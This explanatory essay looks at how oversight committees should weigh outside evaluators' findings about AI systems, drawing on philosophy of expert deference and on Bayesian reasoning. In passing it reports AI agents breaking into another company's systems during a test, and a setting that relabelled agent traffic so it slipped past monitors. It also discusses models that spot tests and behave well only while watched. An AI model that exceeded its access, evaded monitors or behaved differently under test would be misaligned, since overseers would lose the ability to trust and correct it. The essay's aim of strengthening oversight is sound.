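# Calibrated trust in expert assessments of AI systems

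## What a verifier reports and why a committee depends on it

In an expert assessment of an AI system, people with the skill and access to test the system examine it or the company practices around it. A board committee, an oversight trust or a regulator then uses the result to decide whether the developer may train the system further, release it or keep it in use. Trust in an assessment is calibrated when its strength matches the evidence that the assessors are reliable on the question at hand. The idea comes from research on how people rely on machines. It became a practical matter for AI companies in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside examiners work inside their offices.

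A *verifier* is a person or small team who examines an AI system and reports on its behaviour. Companies and researchers also call them evaluators, auditors or assessors. A *committee* is the group that must make a decision based on that report and cannot repeat the work. A *finding* is what the verifier asserts about the system, as distinct from an observation or a recommendation. "The model did not switch off its monitor in any of 400 test runs" is an observation, "the model does not evade monitoring" is a finding, and "release the model" is a recommendation. A committee can believe the observation and still doubt the finding, because the 400 runs may have missed the circumstances in which the model would misbehave.

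### Verifiers and the committees that read them

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many verifiers work for non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Transluce, and SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology. Others work for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Consulting firms have also begun to enter the field. In September 2026, Accenture agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

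A verifier typically puts questions or staged scenarios to a model and studies the responses, either to measure what the model can do or to look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying to users. Some verifiers examine a company's safety procedures instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the result as "a claim or assessment" that outside teams reach by their own methods. These claims can be broad, as in the four that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research is to assess at OpenAI, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not incentivise models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Most of these assert that something is absent, so their reliability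 depends on how well the verifier searched for it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is one of the bodies that read such reports. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the committee gets the complete findings. METR similarly prepared a private report for each participating developer before it wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

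Anthropic's counterpart is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose members of its board. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) names both the committee and the Trust as places where a verifier's serious or unresolved concerns should go.

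Until 2026 verifiers mostly tested models from outside, through an interface the developer opened to them before release. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to *embedded assessments*, in which outsiders have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. At the end of the month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging among other things to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Legislators have asked for something narrower. Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor every year to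 check that they comply with the law, including its requirement to publish a framework that covers the use of third parties in assessing catastrophic risk. Such an audit can establish that a company followed the rules without assessing how any particular model behaves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluation of models, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

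The promises became more concrete in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named as participants Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that analyses the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the accord. Transluce, which is due to start six weeks on site in early December, says its access is not "employee-like", and several researchers complained of the same shortfall in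 Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Verifiers have proposed some in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, whose conditions include a ban on payment that depends on what the verifier finds.

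### Why the committee cannot repeat the work

Even a board committee with the right to request any company record needs expertise to examine a model. The evidence about hidden misbehaviour is in monitoring systems, copies of the model saved during training and the raw text of the model's reasoning, and a reader has to know what to look for. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single software setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Committees outside the company also have less information to work with. Anthropic withholds some relevant details from the public because malicious actors could use them or because they are commercially sensitive.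 In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many such details should stay confidential, and argue that public transparency alone therefore cannot produce "well-calibrated trust".

Skill matters most where a test can mislead. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. NPR quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warning that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Faultless transcripts can come from a well-behaved model or from one that noticed the test, and telling the two apart is specialist work with no settled method. A former central banker brings the Trust long experience of crises and institutions but has to rely on someone else for this question, as would a machine-learning researcher who had only the report.

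Even verifiers have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before its release, but SecureBio got only four. According to the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Apollo's team of six is to spend four months at OpenAI. A committee that meets for a few hours cannot match either effort, and it could not make up the work later because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

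The committee must therefore decide how much weight to give the report. It could easily give too little. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that these assessments "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about development. The right weight depends on how reliable the verifier is, and here we need to distinguish two uses of the word "calibrated".

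### Calibrated experts and calibrated trust

An expert is calibrated when the expert's stated confidence matches how often the expert is right. Of the claims that a calibrated verifier makes at 80%, about 80% prove true; of those made at 60%, about 60%. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p* that the verifier uses:

P(the claim is true | the verifier states *p*) = *p*

Calibration is a property of a long run of claims, so no single finding can show whether a verifier is calibrated. Calibration alone also does not make a verifier useful. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault. A verifier who examined nothing and wrote "10% likely to be faulty" about every model would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a committee tell a faulty model from a sound one.

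Trust in a verifier is calibrated when the reader relies on the verifier's claims as much as their accuracy warrants. A verifier who says 90% and is right 70% of the time is badly calibrated, but a committee that knows this record and reads "90%" as 70% trusts the verifier correctly. If another verifier's 80% claims come true 80% of the time, a committee that treats each of them as settled trusts too much. A committee needs to know how far, and in which direction, a verifier's stated confidence differs from their actual accuracy on the kind of question before it. A good record in measuring what models know about viruses is weak evidence that the same person can catch a model in a deception.

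The phrase "calibrated trust" comes from engineering psychology. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See reviewed research on people who work with automated systems and, following earlier writers, used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. People who trust a machine beyond its abilities rely on it when they should not, and people who trust it too little don't use it when it would help. The idea also applies to human experts, but unlike an autopilot, a verifier may have an employer and want to return next year, so the evidence of reliability has to cover motive as well as competence. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies.

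The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2013 talk that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and withhold trust from the rest, rather than to increase trust in general. By her standard, a programme of outside assessments could fail by making committees more confident if the verifiers had seen too little to justify that confidence.

To trust a source unconditionally is to accept whatever it claims, regardless of its method, record or interests. A committee can test itself for this by asking whether it would still have accepted the report if the verifier had disclosed two days of access instead of three weeks, disclosed a consulting contract with the developer, or reached the opposite conclusion. If the committee would have accepted every one of these versions, its trust is unconditional, even if the finding is true.

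The test is about accepting the verifier's finding. A committee that would release the model whatever the verifier found is ignoring the verifier, which is a different fault. A committee can accept a finding without argument and still pass the test. For example, a patient who takes a surgeon's word, but would leave if they learned that the surgeon had no licence, trusts the surgeon conditionally.

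### One report and three ways to read it

People who agree on all these definitions can still disagree about what to do with a report. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a finished model. An outside verifier spends three weeks on it and reports no serious hidden misbehaviour, meaning no sign that the model deceives its users, sabotages its work or evades its monitors while appearing to comply. A committee must then decide on the release. None of its members has tested the model, so they have only the report and perhaps an hour with its author.

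The difficulty is that a verifier who missed the misbehaviour would write the same sentence as a verifier whose model had none.

One view is that the committee should accept the finding outright, because the verifier is competent and the committee's own amateur doubts are more likely to worsen the decision than improve it. In the strict form of this view, which philosophers call pre-emption, the verifier's judgement replaces the committee's own reasons rather than adding to them. Another view is that the committee should weigh the finding as evidence. The members start with an estimate of how likely a hidden fault is, then lower it a lot if verifiers of this sort usually catch such faults, or very little if they often miss them. The most sceptical view is that the committee should give the verifier's bare judgement no weight and rely only on what it or a third party can check, such as logs,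 test code and results that another team can reproduce.

These views differ on four questions. The first is whether anyone can measure how often a verifier is right about faults that may never come to light, which anyone who wants to weigh the finding needs to know. The second is what a report should disclose and whether readers use the disclosure, which matters to a committee that relies on checking. The third is whether verifiers at AI companies have had enough access and independence to know what they claim to know, since accepting the finding outright is reasonable only if they have. The fourth is how a committee with some knowledge of its own should combine the finding with its own judgement, especially when the two disagree.

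## The case for accepting an expert's finding outright

A committee member who reads that a model shows no serious hidden misbehaviour may want to think the matter through before agreeing. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople who do this are often less rational than those who take the expert's word. He began with the many things we believe without holding the evidence ourselves, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He held that one person, B, can have good reasons to believe a claim because B has good reasons to believe that someone else, A, has good reasons to believe it. B's evidence is that A has carried out the long, systematic inquiry that the question requires. B's belief can be rational even if B cannot repeat that inquiry, judge its quality or understand it.

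Hardwig thinks reading up on the subject does not solve the problem. People who insist on thinking for themselves about everything end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A patient should not diagnose himself, even after some study. He can ask other doctors about his own doctor, but then he depends on them. Laypeople may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge them, so a layperson may have to give up an objection that still seems good to them. For example, a board member could ask whether the model had recognised the tests, but would have to let the verifier decide whether that possibility undermines the finding.

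Experts also take each other's work on trust. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them told him that building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If it is irrational to believe things on trust, then much of modern physics is irrational too.

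This is a good argument against redoing the verifier's work, but it doesn't establish how strongly the committee should believe the result. In *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, a study of expert witnesses in English law, Ward (2016) replies that our dependence on experts to vouch for other experts is a reason for scepticism. Forensic scientists have certified one another's expertise and appeared to agree when nobody had rigorously tested key assumptions of their disciplines. AI verifiers also work in a small field, so a committee that asks one about another runs a similar risk.

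### Pre-emption, from action to belief

Hardwig explains why a layperson should defer, and the theory of pre-emption addresses what should happen to the layperson's own reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the theory for authority over action. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the arbitrator considers the reasons on both sides and gives a ruling, which then replaces those reasons. If the parties weighed the ruling against the same reasons again, they would defeat the purpose of having an arbitrator. Raz argued that people should follow an authority in this way if they will do the right thing more often than by judging each case for themselves.

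Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that when I learn that an authority believes a claim *p*, that fact "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". I may treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by adopting their belief than by working it out myself. Her main examples are not technical. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says the 2012 book was meant to defend belief on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, to readers who value autonomy.

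Other defenders of pre-emption have looked for a different justification. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that pre-emption is central to authority over belief but argues that Zagzebski cannot borrow Raz's justification, because authority over belief differs from authority over action in important ways. Keren has also analysed trust itself in terms of pre-emptive reasons. In *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*, Jäger sets out and rejects a related argument that trusting someone means lowering one's guard, and that people who keep their own reasons in reserve have not lowered it. This argument is of little help to a committee that still has to decide whether to lower its guard.

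Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*, derive a limited form of pre-emption from the familiar idea of an *undercutting defeater*, which is a reason to think that a piece of evidence does not support what it seemed to support. Someone who sees red widgets on a factory line has reason to believe that the widgets are red. If a colleague then mentions that a red lamp is shining on them, their red appearance is no longer evidence of their colour. They say that an expert's judgement undercuts a layperson's evidence in the same way. The expert has usually considered that evidence already and evaluated it better, so the layperson should stop relying on it directly.

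Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, argues that if laypeople add their own evidence to an expert's judgement, their conclusion will differ at least slightly from the expert's. Since the expert has already given that evidence its proper weight, the difference is most likely a mistake. Suppose a verifier takes a model's two evasive answers into account and puts the probability of a hidden fault at 5%. A committee member who raises it to 15% because of the same two answers is counting them twice.

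Even Ward, who rejects pre-emption in general, accepts the point about double-counting. In one English case, a forensic scientist compared the defendant's face with a security camera image, and the Court of Appeal held that this evidence, together with the jury's own view of the images, was enough to convict. Ward objects that the jurors were looking at the same features as the scientist. Seeing them might have helped the jurors understand the scientist's evidence, but it could not make that evidence stronger.

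### The track-record argument

Raz's reasoning about results can also be put in numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a verifier is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions about AI systems and that a committee using its own judgement is right on 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that both are right on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of questions. Over 1,000 questions this gives:

| | Committee right | Committee wrong |
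|---|---|---|
| **Verifier right** | 630 | 270 |
| **Verifier wrong** | 70 | 30 |

A committee that always accepts the verifier's answer is right 900 times. The two disagree on 340 questions, and because each question has only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time. If the committee overrides the verifier in half of these disagreements, chosen at random, it throws away 135 right answers and corrects 35 wrong ones:

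900 − 135 + 35 = 800

Suppose a verifier is right on 90% of questions and a committee on 70%. If the committee overrides the verifier on a random half of their disagreements, the accuracy of the final answers falls from 90% to 80%. If it overrides every disagreement, accuracy falls to 70%, the committee's own rate. Whether the two make errors independently affects how often they disagree, but not these totals.

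A committee can do better than the verifier only if it chooses its overrides well. Let *s* be the share of disagreements in which the committee overrides, and *r* the share of those overrides in which the committee is right. Then:

accuracy = 0.90 + 0.34 × *s* × (2*r* − 1)

The last term is positive only when *r* is greater than one half, so the committee must be right in more than half of the disagreements in which it overrides the expert. With random overrides, it is right in only 70 of 340 (about 21%).

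To get above one half, the committee needs a sign that is much more common when the verifier is wrong than when it is right. Suppose the testing software crashed in 35 of the 70 disagreements where the verifier was wrong and in 27 of the 270 where it was right. If the committee overrode only those 62 findings, it would correct 35 answers and spoil 27, for a total of 908 correct answers. This would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though crashes were five times as common when the verifier was wrong.

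A committee's feeling of certainty is a poor reason to override an expert. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts*, an overview of the debate, describes how defenders of full deference often appeal to overconfidence. An ideal reasoner might give the expert's view a great deal of weight and their own a little. But real people know they tend to overrate their own judgement, so they may do better with the simpler rule of deferring completely. Experiments can test how well people choose when to override advice.

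The argument has two weaknesses as a guide to releasing AI systems. It gives every error equal weight, although releasing a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a safe one. Also, where faults are rare, even a verifier who always reports "no fault" will be right most of the time.

The argument's other weakness, which Ward raises against Zagzebski, is that it overlooks degrees of belief. In the table, the verifier's answer is right in 630 of the 660 cases where the committee agrees with it (95%) but in only 270 of the 340 where the committee disagrees (79%). Accepting the verifier's answer is the better choice either way, but a committee that wants to be 90% sure before it releases a model has reason to care whether its own members reached the same answer. Grundmann could reply that the example assumes independent errors, and that a committee whose opinion rests only on what the verifier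 has already considered would learn nothing from its own agreement. The dispute therefore depends on whether the committee knows anything that the verifier did not take into account.

### Absurd findings and dishonest experts

The best-known objection to pre-emption, made by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, is that if an expert's word replaces all my own reasons, I have none left for rejecting a claim that is obviously false. Zagzebski had considered the case of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replied that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority.

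Grundmann thinks this reply fails. If the patient's own medical reasons carry no weight, the patient cannot use them to question the doctor's authority, just as looking at the widgets again cannot show that the colleague was wrong about the lamp. He proposes that an expert's judgement pre-empts only reasons from the expert's field, so the patient can still use other knowledge. For example, the patient can reason that they would probably have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. Similarly, a listener can use basic physics to reject a forecast that it will rain potatoes, and anyone who knows some logic can reject a biologist's theory that contradicts itself.

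Committee members often know enough to spot errors in an expert's report, even if they have no skill in testing models. They might notice that the report describes 400 test runs while the attached log contains 380, or that the verifier claims to have examined a version of the model that did not exist on the date given.

Grundmann goes through eight outrageous judgements and concludes that a layperson can reject six of them on such grounds. In the other two cases, he accepts that someone cut off from other sources could rationally believe something false. One is a variant of the pills case in which the patient has no access to outside medical knowledge. The other is Lackey's example of a trusted pastor who tells an isolated community that women are morally inferior to men. Grundmann considers this an acceptable downside because some judgements that sound absurd are true. In the Monty Hall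 puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that does not hide the prize, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but about 85% of people in experiments refuse to switch.

Lackey has also raised the problem of the predatory expert, who exploits other people's deference to harm them, as when a doctor passes off abuse as treatment. This is harder to answer, since the expert may be fully competent and the victim's doubts may concern the expert's own field. Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse deference if the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome, or is protecting colleagues. He adds that such complaints matter more for laypeople than for fellow experts, who can detect a colleague's bias by testing the arguments. But this exception doesn't help a victim who has no evidence of bad faith and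 nobody else to ask.

The objections are especially strong for the verification of AI systems. Worsnip observes that Lackey's examples are more convincing against deference to one expert than against deference to a broad consensus, because a large majority of genuine experts will rarely agree on something absurd. A committee usually has a report from one person or a small team. If it has consulted nobody else, it is much like Grundmann's isolated patient. A second verifier would give it the kind of outside evidence that Grundmann's answer requires.

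### Reasons and understanding

Other critics accept that the expert's view should usually prevail but ask why people should discard good reasons of their own. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, considers people who already agree with the authority. Someone who works out a correct proof and then hears a mathematician confirm it should become more confident in it. Under pre-emption, they would set the proof aside and believe the theorem only because the mathematician does. Jäger prefers a "Socratic" authority, who helps other people understand.

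Dormandy (2018), in *Epistemic Authority: Preemptive Reasons or Proper Basing?*, argues that people who have reasons for a belief and don't use them make that belief less well justified. She proposes that they instead base the belief on both the authority's word and any other reasons they have. She claims this can lead to the truth as reliably as pre-emption, and in some ways more so.

Grundmann argues that an expert's word is a safer basis for belief than a layperson's own reasoning, even when the two agree, because the layperson may have reached the right answer by luck. He grants that understanding has value, but says laypeople should first accept what the expert says and then practise reasoning towards it. Once their reasoning regularly leads to the expert's conclusions, they have become experts themselves and can rely on it.

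A committee deciding whether to release a model has no time to learn the expert's methods in depth. But it needs some understanding of how the expert reached a finding, because developers keep changing their models. If the committee knows that a finding rests on reading the model's written reasoning, it can see that the finding may no longer hold when the developer changes how the model produces that reasoning. Otherwise, it would have to ask the expert after every change.

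### Strong and weak authority

Ward distinguishes two ways of treating an expert as an authority. If I give an expert *strong authority*, I believe what the expert says as firmly as the expert does. This corresponds to Zagzebski's pre-emption. If I give the expert *weak authority*, I treat the expert's statement as evidence and weigh it by how good my evidence is that the expert's conclusions are usually true. Ward holds that courts, and anyone else who must publicly justify their reliance on experts, should give them only weak authority.

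*R v Dallagher*, an English murder case, shows the danger. A witness who claimed expertise in identifying people by ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left marks on the victim's window. The judge told the jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct, but the technique was so undeveloped that they had no basis for sharing the witness's confidence. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial without criticising the judge's direction, and the case collapsed when DNA from the mark turned out not to be the defendant's.

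Ward finds a better model in the Scottish case of *Davie v Edinburgh Corporation*. Mr Davie claimed that blasting for a new sewer had cracked his house. An engineer applied a published formula and testified that the house was too far away for the blasting to have cracked it. No other expert contradicted him, but the judge found for Mr Davie, partly because the cracks had appeared at the time of the blasting. The appeal court upheld the decision. Lord Cooper said that experts must give the court the means of testing their conclusions, and that a scientist's bare assertion will normally carry little weight.

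Zagzebski's condition for authority is also less demanding than it may seem. Ward points out that an expert can be more reliable than I am and still not reliable enough to believe. Suppose a verifier detects 60% of serious hidden faults and the committee would detect 10% on its own. The committee should prefer the verifier's opinion to its own, but it may still lack good reason to release the model.

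The two kinds of authority differ less in practice as the evidence about the expert improves. Ward accepts that we sometimes know enough about an expert's reliability to believe them almost as fully as strong authority would require. His example is a fingerprint examiner who has judged 99% of test prints correctly. If a committee's verifier had a similar record, the committee could accept most findings without much further argument and explain publicly why it did so.

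### What a committee must know before it defers

These defenders all ask laypeople to defer only when there is evidence that the person is an authority on the question at hand. Grundmann defines experts by their greater reliability with a particular method, so their authority may not extend to everything in their field. Astrophysicists predict a comet's return far better than laypeople do, but they are no better at seeing with the naked eye that it has appeared. *Misplaced trust in expertise* calls people who speak with authority outside their own field "epistemic trespassers". It also describes "rogue experts", who are competent but keep giving unreliable advice, so credentials alone are not enough.

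Verifiers may also go beyond their expertise when they move from findings to recommendations. Worsnip notes that an epidemiologist's knowledge of how a virus spreads does not settle how to balance the harm of infection against the harm of isolation. Whether a 2% chance of sabotage is acceptable is likewise a question of values, on which a verifier has no special authority.

Grundmann sets three further conditions. The committee must have no reason to think that it holds relevant evidence the verifier has not seen, that the verifier relied on considerations from outside their field, or that equally rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If a board committee has received an employee's complaint about the model that the verifier does not know about, it fails the first condition and should not set the complaint aside. The last condition is hard to meet where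 verifiers have no settled method, as when they try to tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only because it detected the test.

Pre-emption is therefore a conditional form of trust. The committee must not reargue the finding from its own amateur reading of the transcripts, but unlike a committee that trusts unconditionally, it must find out about the verifier and stop deferring if the conditions fail.

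A committee can believe it is deferring to expertise when it is not. If it reads only the summary, it will miss a later statement that the verifier had four days for the work or could not see the model's reasoning. If it never asks about method, it cannot know whether the verifier is an authority on the question at hand, because a different method may call for a different expert. The same is true if it accepts a report because of the organisation's name, or relies on an old finding without asking whether the model has changed. Without any skill in testing models, members can ask what the verifier did, how it has performed on similar questions, who paid for the work, and what it was unable to see. They should also decide before reading the report which answers would lead them to reject it.

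## The case for weighing a finding as evidence

A committee can accept that it should not reargue a verifier's finding and still not know how firmly to believe it. On the evidential view, the committee treats the report as an event, namely that a particular verifier wrote a particular sentence after a certain amount of work. Members then ask how probable that event would be if the model had a serious hidden fault, and how probable if it had none. The further apart the two probabilities are, the more the report should change their minds. This is the same idea as Ward's "weak authority", with probability theory used to do the calculation.

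### From a report to a probability

The calculation needs three numbers. The *prior* is the probability the committee assigns to a fault before reading the report. The *detection rate* is how often the verifier reports a fault when there is one, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it reports one when there is none.

Let F stand for "the model has a serious hidden fault" and R for the report that the committee received. The definition of conditional probability gives one equation for a fault and another for no fault:

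P(F | R) = P(R | F) × P(F) / P(R)

P(no F | R) = P(R | no F) × P(no F) / P(R)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(R), the overall probability of such a report:

P(F | R) / P(no F | R) = [P(F) / P(no F)] × [P(R | F) / P(R | no F)]

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the odds of a fault after the report (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the report if there is a fault, divided by its probability if there is none. A ratio of 1 means the report is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

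In an invented example, the committee's prior is 10%, the verifier's detection rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Over 1,000 models of this kind, the committee would expect:

| | Verifier reports a fault | Verifier reports no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault present** | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| **No fault** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 880 models with a clean report, 25 have a fault, or about 2.8%. Of the 120 models with an alarm, 75 have a fault, or 62.5%. The odds formula gives the same results. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 9. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.05 = 15, which makes the odds 15 to 9. A clean report has a ratio of 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, which makes the odds about 1 to 34.

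The alarm is much stronger evidence than the clean report, even though both come from the same person doing the same work. The alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 15, while the clean report divides them by only 3.8. This verifier rarely raises an alarm about a sound model, so a real fault is the most likely explanation when it happens. But the verifier misses a quarter of all faults, so a faulty model can fairly easily get a clean report.

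Which improvement to the verifier helps more therefore depends on whether it raises an alarm or gives a clean report. If the verifier cut false alarms from 5% to 1%, an alarm would raise the probability of a fault to 89%, but a clean report would still leave it at 2.7%. If the verifier instead caught 95% of faults, a clean report would lower the probability to 0.6%. AI developers mostly want verifiers to confirm that some misbehaviour is absent, so a committee usually most needs to know the detection rate.

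An accuracy figure alone does not show how strong a finding is as evidence. The verifier in the example is correct on 930 of the 1,000 models. A verifier who always reported "no fault" would be correct on 900, but those reports would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and so provide no evidence about whether a model is faulty.

Readers who know the error rates can still misread them by taking a 5% false-alarm rate to mean a 5% chance that a given alarm is false. In the example, that chance is 37.5%. If only 1% of models had the fault, it would be about 87%, because the few faulty models would produce fewer alarms than the many sound ones. The same mistake makes readers too pessimistic about a clean report. When a verifier misses 25% of faults, the chance that a model with a clean report has a fault is lower than 25%, because most models had no fault to miss.

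A clean report also changes which faults the committee should worry about. Suppose that 60 of the 100 faulty models misbehave carelessly and the verifier catches 57 of them, while 40 conceal their misbehaviour and the verifier catches 18. The detection rate is still 75%, but 22 of the 25 faulty models that the verifier misses are concealing their misbehaviour. After a clean report, the committee can therefore worry much less about faults in general, but only slightly less about concealed ones.

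The likelihood ratio also depends on how the verifier produced the finding. If the committee learns that the verifier had two days instead of three weeks, it might lower its estimate of the detection rate from 75% to 30%. The same clean report would then leave a 7.6% chance of a fault instead of 2.8%. A committee that does not change its estimate at all after learning this is trusting the verifier unconditionally.

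### What becomes of the committee's own evidence

Grundmann's warning against counting evidence twice fits into this calculation. If a committee also has evidence E of its own, it multiplies the odds again by P(E | F, R) / P(E | no F, R), where both probabilities are conditional on the report. If E consists of two evasive answers that the verifier has already considered and judged correctly, they add nothing to the verifier's conclusion. The ratio is then 1, and the committee should not change its estimate, as pre-emption also implies.

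Suppose, by contrast, that an employee made a complaint the verifier never saw, and that such a complaint is three times as likely if there is a fault, whatever the verifier reported. After a clean report, the complaint would raise the probability of a fault from 2.8% to about 8%. The evidential view thus treats pre-emption as correct in the special case where the committee has nothing to add. It also allows for intermediate cases, in which the verifier saw the evidence but may have misjudged it.

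### Why errors limit the weight of any finding

Verifiers sometimes report results that look almost conclusive, such as thousands of test runs without a failure. Forensic DNA evidence shows why readers should be careful with such figures.

Suppose a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA matches DNA from a crime scene. If the suspect did not leave the DNA, the report could have come about in two ways. The suspect may share the DNA profile by coincidence, which has probability *m*. Or the profiles may differ and the laboratory may have reported a match by mistake, for example by switching two samples, which has probability *e*. If we assume that the laboratory would certainly report a match when the suspect is the source, the likelihood ratio is:

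1 / [*m* + *e* × (1 − *m*)]

If the probability of a coincidental DNA match is one in a billion and the laboratory makes no errors, a reported match favors the samples coming from the same person by a billion to one. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand comparisons of different profiles, the match favors that conclusion by only about a thousand to one. A better DNA test that made coincidences a thousand times rarer would then add almost nothing, because nearly all of the remaining doubt is about the laboratory.

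The possibility of laboratory error can decide a case. Police who search a large database may find a suspect against whom they have no other evidence, so the prior odds are perhaps 1 to 1,000. If the risk of error means that a match multiplies those odds by only a thousand, they become even, although only one person in a billion shares the profile. Yet in the early 2000s American juries typically heard the probability of a coincidental match and rarely heard how often laboratories made mistakes. Some experts had even testified that false matches were impossible, which was true only if the test was defined to exclude human error.

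Such an error contributed to Timothy Durham's conviction for rape in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1993. Eleven witnesses placed him in another state, but the evidence against him included the young victim's identification and a DNA match. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the rapist's, and it mistook the mixture for one man's profile. Later tests excluded Durham, and he left prison in 1997.

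A run of clean tests on an AI model has the same limit. Suppose a faulty model would switch off its monitor in 1% of test runs, independently each time. The chance that it would never do so in 400 runs is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. With 4,000 runs, the chance falls to a few in a billion billion. But if there is also a 10% chance that a faulty model recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them, the chance of a clean record from a faulty model is 11.6% after 400 runs and 10% after 4,000. If the committee starts with a 10% prior that the model is faulty, and assumes that a sound model always passes, it would lower that probability to 1.3% after 400 clean runs and 1.1% after 4,000, so ten times as much testing would barely change its estimate.

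A committee should look for the most likely way the whole procedure could have produced a false result. This might be a model that recognises the tests, a monitor that misses some of the traffic, or a mix-up over which version of the model the verifier examined. Reducing one of these risks from 10% to 2% strengthens the finding more than adding another 3,600 runs.

The average error rate is only a starting point, because the weight of a finding depends on the chance of an error that would have produced this particular report. A laboratory that switches samples once in 500 cases is less likely than that to have switched two samples it tested in different years. Similarly, a verifier who checked which version of the model was running has removed one possible source of error from the finding.

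### When several verifiers agree

The committee can seek a second opinion to reduce the effect of one verifier's errors. If the two verifiers err independently, the committee can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two clean reports from verifiers like the one in the example would lower the probability of a fault from 10% to about 0.8%. If one verifier raised an alarm and the other did not, the probability would be about 30%. The two reports would not cancel out, because the alarm is stronger evidence than the clean report.

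Verifiers who work in similar ways tend to miss the same faults, and multiplying the ratios then gives their agreement too much weight. If the second verifier misses 60% of the faults that the first one missed, rather than 25%, and their false alarms remain independent, two clean reports leave a 1.8% chance of a fault. If the second verifier always misses what the first one missed and raises false alarms about the same sound models, the chance stays at 2.8%, where it was after the first report.

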